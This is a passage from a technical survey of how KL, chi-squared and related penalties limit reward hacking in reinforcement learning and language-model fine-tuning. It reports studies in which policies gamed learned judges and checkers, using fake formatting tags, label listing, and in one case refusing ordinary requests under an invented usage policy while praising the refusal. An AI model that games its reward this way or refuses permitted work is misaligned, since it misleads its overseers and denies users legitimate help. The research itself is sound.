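which is of order √q for small q, compared with 1/log(1/q) under a KL limit. A cap of c on the probability ratio allows at most c · q. The table uses budgets chosen to allow roughly the same increase at q = 1/1,000.

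| Reference probability | KL divergence ≤ 0.1 nats | Chi-squared divergence ≤ 1 | Probability ratio ≤ 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 33 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 80 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 200 | 1 in a million | 1 in 33 billion |

How much harm this permits depends on how quickly answers get worse as they get rarer. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also shows that within a chi-squared divergence of D, the true return changes by at most σ · √D. Here σ is the ordinary standard deviation under the reference, which could not be used in the corresponding KL formula. In the example, a chi-squared limit of 0.1 allows a loss of at most 0.19, while a KL limit of 0.1 nats allows 0.42.

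A chi-squared limit therefore bounds the loss whenever the true reward has finite variance under the reference. This covers many heavy-tailed rewards for which a KL limit gives no guarantee. For example, the variance is finite if the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/x³ but infinite if it is 1/x², so the bound holds only in the first case. A cap on the probability ratio bounds the loss as long as the average loss under the reference is finite.

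A finite variance can still be very large. If the exploit were worth −10,000, σ would be about 316, and a chi-squared limit of 0.1 would allow a loss of about 100.

Chi-squared limits do little to stop a policy from dropping answers. Russo notes that a policy can put all its probability on one answer and stay within the limit if the reference gave that answer often enough. In the example, a policy that always gives the good answer has a divergence of about 1 from the reference, compared with 999 for a policy that always gives the exploit.

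### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

In 2016, Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which caps probability ratios directly. It ranks the reference policy's possible answers by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction f, keeping their relative probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition that also covers ties at the threshold.

A quantilizer makes each answer in the top fraction f 1/f times as likely as it was under the reference policy. It never gives the other answers, except possibly those tied at the threshold, so no probability ratio exceeds 1/f. For any harm we can express as a non-negative cost, if the reference policy's expected cost is C, the quantilizer's is at most C/f, however flawed the proxy.

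In the example, if the cost is 10 for the exploit and 0 otherwise, C is 0.01. Choosing from the top half removes the plain answer and doubles the exploit's share to 0.2 percent, and the true return rises to 0.978. Choosing from the top tenth raises the exploit's share to 1 percent and the expected cost to 0.1, exactly at the limit, and the true return falls to 0.89. With the top hundredth, the exploit's share is 10 percent and the true return is −0.1. The proxy return rises from 1.008 to 1.04 to 1.4.

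*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. The draw is probably safe, even if we can't vouch for any particular apple. But this assumes that the heap can be trusted, and the paper raises the questions of where such a distribution comes from and how a designer would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable risk. Adjusting the fraction appears to improve performance while raising the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to keep the method if it modifies itself or builds other agents.

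*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. The agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. If 50 states pass the threshold and one is corrupt, the agent has a 2 percent chance of choosing it. If the corrupt state had the highest observed reward, an agent that maximized observed reward would choose it every time.

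Best-of-n sampling, which returns the top-scoring of n answers from the reference, also caps the probability ratio at n. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the n, and the chance of this is at most n times the answer's reference probability. The expected cost is therefore at most n · C. The same cap follows from the formula for soft best-of-n sampling in Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. They also cite an upper bound of log n − 1 + 1/n on the KL divergence.

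In the example, the true return of best-of-n is highest at n = 6, at 0.919, and falls below the reference's from n = 48. The best-of-6 policy has a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats. The KL-penalized optimum has a negative true return at the same divergence, so a policy at a given KL divergence from the reference can be much better or much worse than the reference. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of answers, so its policy is the same whether the exploit scores 5 or 5,000.

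Another common method trains a model only on its own answers that pass a test. For a single prompt, an answer's probability ratio is its chance of passing divided by the average pass rate, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the average pass rate. Russo proves that this procedure exactly solves an improvement problem with a limit on chi-squared divergence. The size of the limit depends on how much the pass rate varies between actions, so the policy barely moves when the pass rate varies little. For example, if two equally likely actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, one round of training raises the overall success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent.

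If the test is only a proxy for success, the gain in the one-prompt case is again r · σ · √χ², where r is now the correlation between passing the test and the true reward. A stricter test can increase the divergence while weakening this correlation. In a simulation with 100 options, Russo counted an outcome as a success if it exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold at first favored the one reliably good option. Beyond a certain point, it favored options with mediocre averages and occasional very high outcomes, and the policy became worse than the reference.

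All these caps apply to whole answers. A cap on each token's ratio is much weaker, because the ratios multiply. A limit of 1.1 per token lets the probability of a 100-token answer rise by a factor of nearly 14,000.

### Small changes in actions over many steps

When an environment responds to each action, small changes in behavior can also take a policy to different states. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the new policy's and the reference's action probabilities in any state. The performance difference lemma, a standard result that Russo also uses, gives

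J(π) − J(π₀) = Σ w(s) · Σ (π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)) · Q(s, a),

where the outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions. Here w(s) is the new policy's discounted number of visits to state s, and Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a there and following the reference afterwards. Every Q lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the inner sum is at most δ/(1 − γ) in size. The visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the return changes by at most

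δ / (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because the policy can err at every step, and the other because an error can affect all later rewards. The earlier example of an agent in a room comes close to this bound. With γ = 0.99, a 0.1 percent chance per step of leaving for good lowers the return from 100 to 91, a loss of 9, compared with a bound of 10. In a one-step problem, the same δ could lower the return by at most 0.001.

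The change is much clearer in the visit counts, where the share of time spent in the room falls from 100 percent to 91 percent. In the blood glucose simulator used by Laidlaw and colleagues, one policy had action probabilities close to those of the reference policy but usually gave slightly less insulin, and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

Theorem A.5 turns this into an impossibility result. For any correlation r between 0 and 1, any divergence measure from a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, and any penalty that increases with the divergence between action probabilities, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy improves the penalized objective but has a lower true return than the reference.

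The construction has four states. The rewards agree in two of them, which are included only to produce the right correlation. In the third state the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1, and in the fourth these values are reversed. The reference moves from the third to the fourth with a probability of 1 − γ per step, and the harmful policy does so with twice that probability. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.5, the harmful policy leaves the third state on 2 percent of steps there, compared with 1 percent for the reference. The proxy return rises by 0.083 and the true return falls by the same amount, while the average KL divergence between the action probabilities is only about 0.0003 nats per step.

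A KL penalty would need a coefficient of about 250 to outweigh the gain from this change, and the required coefficient grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The penalty on visit counts from Theorem 5.1 is 0.144, which already exceeds the gain of 0.083.

The result is limited in scope because the environment is chosen after the penalty. If a designer knows the horizon, a hard cap on action probabilities does limit the loss, to at most δ/(1 − γ)². But the cap must be very tight, since guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of 100 with γ = 0.99 requires a δ of no more than 0.0001.

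For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, the divergence between answer probabilities equals the divergence between visit counts, because the policy has no influence over which prompts it receives. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for KL divergence the two remain equal if each token counts as a separate action, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They generally differ when a user or a tool replies, because the reply partly determines the next state.

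### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in five environments. Besides traffic control, they used:

- a pandemic simulator, in which the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits some political costs;
- the glucose simulator, in which the true reward measures health risk and the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin;
- a chatbot with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a reward model with 70 million parameters and judged by one with 8 billion;
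- a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered.

Large environments have too many states and actions to list visit counts for each, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish those visited by the new policy from those visited by the reference. At its optimum, this network outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' visit frequencies. The training algorithm subtracts a penalty based on that ratio from the proxy reward at each step.

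The table gives the median true return over five runs with each method's best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, chi-squared | Visits, KL | Visits, chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
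| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained without a penalty exploited the proxy in every environment. Limits on action probabilities prevented the worst exploitation, but did not really improve on the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose simulators. With a chi-squared penalty on visits, the glucose policy achieved about 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the best variant used KL divergence and compared only the states visited. It reached −10.24, only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

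The evidence for limiting visited states is stronger than the evidence for preferring chi-squared to KL divergence. Except in the tomato world, the choice of divergence changes the results much less than the choice of limit does in the glucose simulator. For the chatbot, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is small, and the KL runs varied more. When another language model compared the chatbots' answers with the reference's, the median win rate was 52.8 percent with chi-squared divergence and 51.5 percent with KL divergence. But one of the five KL runs won only 11.9 percent of comparisons, while the worst chi-squared run won 52 percent. The main benefit of chi-squared divergence may be fewer failed runs, although five runs are too few to establish how often they fail.

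The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best penalty weight, which a designer could not do. In the traffic simulator, the best weight for a chi-squared penalty on state-action visits gave a median true reward of −1.15, with little variation between runs. Half that weight gave a similar median, but the standard deviation was about 30, so some runs failed badly. At a quarter of the weight, the median fell to −54.35.

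In each of the four simulated environments, the best weight tested for the most effective chi-squared penalty was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation. Under Theorem 5.1, this is the recommended weight when r is about 0.98. If the pattern held elsewhere, designers could choose a starting weight without knowing the true reward, but four environments and a coarse grid of weights are weak evidence for a general rule.

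### When no penalty weight is enough

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, trained three policies in each of four grid worlds. The reference policy learned in a safe version without the exploit, the second learned from the flawed reward and hacked it, and the third, the desired policy, learned from the true reward. The researchers then checked whether any positive penalty weight on visit-count divergence would rank the desired policy above the other two.

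Write J for a policy's proxy return and D for its distance from the reference. The desired policy beats the reference only if

λ < (J_desired − J_reference) / D_desired.

If the hacking policy is farther away than the desired one, the desired policy beats it only if

λ > (J_hacking − J_desired) / (D_hacking − D_desired).

Suppose the reference policy has a proxy return of 5, the desired policy has a return of 10 at a distance of 2 from the reference, and the hacking policy has a return of 20 at a distance of 3. The penalty weight would have to be below 2.5 for the desired policy to score higher than the reference, and above 10 for it to score higher than the hacking policy. No weight meets both conditions, so a penalty strong enough to stop the hacking would also stop the improvement.

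The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. The researchers turned the learned action values into two kinds of policy. One made higher-valued actions more likely, and the other took the highest-valued action except when it explored at random, 5 percent of the time.

| Grid world | Graded, chi-squared | Graded, KL | Mostly best action, chi-squared | Mostly best action, KL |
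|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each run could use its own weight, so even the higher percentages do not mean that a single weight would have worked across runs.

These results are compatible with Theorem 5.1, which only limits how far the true return can fall below the reference's and does not guarantee that the penalized objective will favor the best policy. The test also compared only three policies. Some intermediate policy might have improved on the reference without hacking, and a search over all policies might have found it. The result still matters to a designer who wants more than a modest improvement, because a large improvement usually requires behavior that the reference rarely shows.

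Both papers use the tomato world, with opposite results. Laidlaw and colleagues made their reference policy by adding 10 percent random actions to a policy trained on the true reward. The desired behavior was therefore already common in the reference, and a penalty based on visited states worked very well. Opryshko and colleagues used a reference trained in a version of the world without the misleading object. Under the chi-squared penalty, a suitable weight existed in at most 30 percent of their runs.

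## KL penalties measured in language-model fine-tuning

The results so far cover either every policy within a limit or the one policy that exactly maximizes the penalized objective. A fine-tuning run usually ends at neither extreme, so the effect of a KL penalty in practice has to be measured experimentally. Experimenters don't have the true reward either, so most use the scores of a much stronger model in its place.

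### A large reward model in place of people

Later studies largely follow the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" reward model, treating its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized language models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Using gold scores let them follow overoptimization from start to finish without collecting a very large number of human judgments.

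They used two methods of optimization, best-of-n sampling and PPO, the latter without a KL penalty in all but one set of experiments. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d · (a − b·log d) for PPO,

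where a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. (The paper writes α and β, but b has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient β.)

For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b, where the slope a − 2bd is zero, and its maximum is a²/4b. A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance a/2b as the maximum score. The gold reward returns to its starting level at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

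For PPO, the slope is a − b − b·log d. It reaches zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward peaks at b · exp(a/b − 1). The gold reward returns to its starting level at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Under PPO, the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks grows exponentially with a/b. Gao and colleagues found that a was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If a better proxy raised a/b from 2 to 3, the gold reward would peak at 7.4 times the KL divergence. Policy size had much less effect on where the peak fell. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

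Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO formula can't be right very close to the initial policy, because its slope there is infinite, which Mroueh's bound rules out for any sub-Gaussian reward. Gao and colleagues also doubt the formula in that region.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to extrapolation, because independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not make the gold reward fall. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, it may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

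### Equal divergence does not mean equal optimization

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the result of the previous one, and without a penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO's gold reward peaked higher.

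"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize a policy. A policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy reward or the gold reward, which stands in for human judgment. A very small but well-aimed change can also alter behavior substantially while adding little divergence.

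*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a benchmark of nine training methods on a model with half a billion parameters, without an explicit KL penalty and with a separate reward model as the gold standard. Three of the methods reached their highest gold reward at a KL divergence of 32 to 33 nats from the reference, with peaks of 0.79, 0.94 and 1.43. PPO reached its peak of 1.20 at 27 nats, and GRPO reached its peak of 1.27 at 39 nats. Several of the methods alter the reward signal, so they were not all maximizing the same thing. Even so, a designer could infer little about a policy's quality from knowing only that it was 33 nats from its reference.

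### The penalty as a way of stopping sooner

In their one set of experiments with a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size and varied the penalty weight. At a given divergence from the reference policy, the gold reward was the same at every penalty weight, including zero. With a stronger penalty, the divergence leveled off earlier and the gold reward stopped changing. They compare this effect to early stopping.

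The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as theory predicts, but it did not measurably raise the gold reward. The gap between the two therefore widened.

Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training algorithm's hyperparameters, most of which they left at their defaults. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the policy's drift from its starting point. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

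*From Approximation to Emergence* gives the standard argument for a KL penalty, which is that maximizing the reward without one can make a policy collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Experiments support this. In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot runs, for example, the policy trained without a penalty ended far below the reference policy, while the penalized policies ended slightly above it.

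The two findings are compatible because comparing policies after a fixed number of steps does not separate the shape of the curve from each policy's position on it. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose the gold reward follows the PPO formula with a = 1 and b = 0.4, and d grows by 0.01 per step until a penalty, if there is one, stops it.

| Run | Final d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
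|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 1,500 steps | 15 | 225 | −1.25 |
| No penalty, stopped after 448 steps | 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| Moderate penalty, 1,500 steps | 5 | 25 | 1.78 |
| Strong penalty, 1,500 steps | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

All four runs lie on one curve. Comparing the runs after 1,500 steps would correctly show that the moderate penalty had prevented a collapse, but comparing the best checkpoint of each run would also correctly show that the penalty had achieved nothing.

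In this picture, the practical advantage of a penalty is that the policy settles, so exactly when training stops matters less. But the designer still has to find the right weight, which takes the same knowledge of the true reward as finding the right time to stop. A weight that is too low lets the policy pass the peak in true reward, and one that is too high gives up much of the possible gain, as in the last row.

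### Training directly on preferences

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a KL penalty of weight β built in. It relies on the fact that, under the best policy for that penalty, an answer's reward equals β times the log of the ratio between its probability under that policy and under the reference policy, plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the language model can learn directly from comparisons, by raising the preferred answer's probability ratio relative to the rejected answer's.

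In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this avoids overoptimization. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The same pattern appeared within single runs. With a low β, which allows more divergence, models did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse as they diverged further. Changing β and changing the length of training therefore had similar effects, as Gao and colleagues had found for PPO.

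Gao's formula for PPO fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact shape of the decline.

The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and overoptimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. In direct methods, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a better proxy. These results are therefore compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that policy size hardly matters but that larger proxies delay the peak.

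### Penalty weights against a language-model judge

Newer training runs often use a language model as the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao's design with such judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores. They then used these judges and GRPO to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

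When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, every policy eventually hacked them. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

To test whether a KL penalty would help, Liu, Yu and colleagues used the largest of these judges, with 14 billion parameters, to train Llama-3.1-8B with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies showed similar reward hacking under the gold standard. The researchers consider this consistent with Gao's result, and they trained their other policies without a penalty because they had not seen it improve performance.

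This is good evidence against relying on ordinary penalty weights, but some penalty could still have worked. A large enough weight would prevent hacking by keeping the policy at its starting point. A weight of 0.1 may also be weaker than it looks. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, here eight, and standardizes their scores by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A penalty weight of β on the standardized scores is therefore equivalent to a weight of β times the standard deviation on the judge's original scores. If the standard deviation is 1, a weight of 0.1 would let the ideal policy favor an answer that scores one point higher by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. The penalty is even weaker if the eight answers score nearly alike, because the standard deviation is smaller.

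Training with judges that reasoned before scoring gave a more worrying result. The policies earned high scores from the gold standard too, but the Llama policy did so by refusing ordinary requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them, and adding an assessment that praised its own refusal. The researchers read more than 100 examples and saw this strategy consistently. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6 percent on creative writing.

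Gao and colleagues did not expect this from their own models, which they thought were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and they warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could do so. Here the gold standard had the same weakness as the proxy, so a plot of gold reward against divergence would have shown no peak. The sweep of penalty weights did not include these judges, so it is unknown whether a penalty would have kept the policy from discovering the strategy.

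The ordinary test of a judge, its agreement with the gold standard, did not predict the outcome of training either. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Yet gold scores fell with training on the first judge and rose with training on the second.

### Moving the reference during training

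Changing the penalty weight has so far only moved policies along a curve, but updating the reference policy during training seems to have moved the curve itself. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed KL penalty with one whose reference they replaced with the current policy about every 200 steps.

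In theory, such resets should only weaken the penalty. One round of exact optimization multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. After k rounds, each starting from the result of the last, the factor is exp(kr/β), the same as for one round with a penalty weight of β/k. Five rounds at 0.3 should therefore lead to the same policy as one round at 0.06.

Ackermann and colleagues tested resetting the reference policy during training on a Reddit summarization task, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Training with and without resets reached similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. When they plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the initial model, resets did better than every fixed KL penalty weight they tried.

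The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won against the dataset's own summaries, as judged by the gold reward model.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

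Resets helped a great deal in three of the four models and made no real difference in the fourth. Resets also weaken the pull towards the initial model, and this alone might have explained the improvement. To check, the researchers kept the original reference and lowered the penalty weight to β/i in round i, which gives each round the same ideal policy as resets. This decaying penalty did better than a fixed one but worse than resets.

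An exact optimizer would reach the same policy by either route, so the difference must come from the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues think that long training within each round leads the policy to flat regions, where small changes to its weights hardly affect the proxy reward. During a run, they measured the gradient size, the largest drop in proxy reward under 32 random changes to the weights, and the reward model's error on the policy's current answers. All three fell late in each round. This fits their explanation, though a correlation within training runs doesn't establish the cause.

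If they are right, the benefit has little to do with staying close to the original policy, because each reset lets the policy move further away. The reward model never changed in the reset experiments, whereas collecting new human feedback in each round corrects the proxy itself. With new feedback, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds would add b · d · log k to the gold reward, assuming that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

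### Penalizing steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues then tried to produce the same effect directly, without a KL penalty. Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the training objective. To estimate the effect of this term, the algorithm computes the gradient, takes a very small step along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two.

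The reasoning is that if the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, a sharp spike in the proxy is probably an error. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which does not hold for text. The method also does not protect against a flat region where the proxy's scores are high but wrong, as the paper acknowledges.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen models to follow general instructions, using a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the results. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty and stopped each run early based on its win rate in training.

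| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty, reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

These results count against the idea that a KL penalty is only a form of early stopping. If it were, an unpenalized run stopped at the right moment should do as well as a penalized one, but here it did worse at all three model sizes. The evidence is not strong, though. For the two smaller models, the researchers could pick the best of five KL weights, a choice that doesn't exist for a run without a penalty. When they repeated the whole procedure twice more for the middle size, with new initial policies and reward models, the win rate with a KL penalty ranged from 25.1 to 38.5 percent,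 a spread larger than the gap between the penalized and unpenalized runs.

The clearest evidence for the penalty comes from a second experiment, on grade-school mathematics problems. One version rewarded correct answers using a fixed rule, and the other used a small language model that was given the correct solution and scored each answer from 1 to 5. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

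| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the judge and no penalty, the larger model fell from solving 37.5 percent of the problems to 1.9 percent. Unpenalized models had learned to add extra brackets and invented formatting tags that confused the judge. With a KL penalty, the larger model's performance improved greatly instead. With the rule, performance did not collapse even without the penalty, and adding the penalty lowered the smaller model's solve rate by 8 percentage points.

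The penalty's benefit is consistent with Gao's curve, since these results were measured at the end of training. In the smaller model's unpenalized run with a judge, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising, so stopping early would also have preserved part of the accuracy gain. The larger model's results also come from a single run per method.

It is less clear why the penalty worked here when a range of weights failed in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues. One difference is that Ackermann and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of a group's scores, so their penalty didn't weaken as those scores became more alike. But the models, tasks and judges also differed, and either paper's result might change with longer training.

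### Current practice

The KL penalty is still the standard method when the reward is a learned model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a typical part of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Developers who train on automatically checked rewards, such as unit tests or known answers to mathematics problems, increasingly leave out the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples of large runs without the penalty, and Kimi K2 as one that kept it. According to Lambert, the recipe for the later Kimi K3 has no penalty towards a reference policy.

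Ackermann and colleagues say the main reason for dropping the penalty is to let the model move further from where it started. To learn long chains of reasoning, a model has to do things its reference rarely does, and a penalty slows this down. Citing Gao, they add that the penalty may not improve performance anyway. Liu, Yu and colleagues left it out for that reason even when training their judges, which were rewarded for how closely their scores matched the gold standard's. Developers who keep the penalty do so to stabilize training rather than to prevent exploitation.

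The smaller model lost 8 points under the fixed rule, which supports the decision to drop that rule. But automatic checks also accept wrong answers, and Wang and colleagues reject the common belief that these checks resist hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites models that were supposed to infer a general rule from labeled examples. The models instead learned to list each example's label, and the checker accepted this because it tested only whether the labels were correct.

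When the reward is a pass-or-fail check, the strength of the KL penalty does not affect what share of the ideal penalized policy's accepted answers are wrong. That policy multiplies the reference probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, because all accepted answers earn the same reward. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 20 percent of the time, gives a wrong answer that the check accepts 10 percent of the time, and fails the check otherwise. With β = 0.5, the ideal policy would be correct 50.7 percent of the time and give an accepted wrong answer 25.3 percent of the time. With almost no penalty, the figures would be 67 and 33 percent. In both cases, as under the reference policy, one accepted answer in three is wrong.

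In the ideal case, correct answers become more common at every step, and no rare answer can come to dominate by getting an extreme score. This may partly explain why developers can often drop the KL penalty without a collapse. But incorrect answers that are accepted as correct also become more common, and changing β doesn't change their share of all accepted answers.

Actual training need not keep the share constant. Moya and colleagues study a policy that follows the gradient of the acceptance rate, with no penalty. Let g, h and n be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They prove that q grows exactly when

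(h − g) · (g − n) + q · |h − g|² > 0.

The first term is positive when changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and, for given gradients, grows with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. If the share rises fast enough, the policy gives fewer correct answers even as it passes the check more often.

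They also prove that no method that relies only on the check's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. If the accepted errors were correct and the correct answers were errors, the check would return the same verdicts and training would produce the same record. Any adjustment that reduced errors in one case would therefore reduce correct answers in the other. The result applies to a KL penalty because the penalty uses only the policy, the reference and the check.

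Information about whether accepted answers are correct has to come from an outside source. Moya and colleagues audited some of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to adjust each update. In their language-model experiment, the acceptance rate had been rising while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed the decline in correctness.

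## Limiting each update and stopping early

PPO and GRPO, the algorithms used in most of these experiments, also limit how far each update moves the policy from the previous one. Researchers introduced this limit because the algorithms use data from the old policy to estimate how well a new policy would perform, and those data become misleading if the new policy behaves very differently.

### Where trust regions come from

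The idea of limiting each update goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. A common method at the time was to estimate the value of each action, then switch to the highest-valued action in every state. If the estimates are off by up to e, this switch can lower the return by up to 2γe/(1 − γ). Kakade and Langford scale returns so that rewards between 0 and 1 give returns between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the bound on the loss is 1.98, which is larger than the whole range of returns.

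Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, mixes a little of the greedy policy π′ into the current policy π:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) · π(a|s) + α · π′(a|s).

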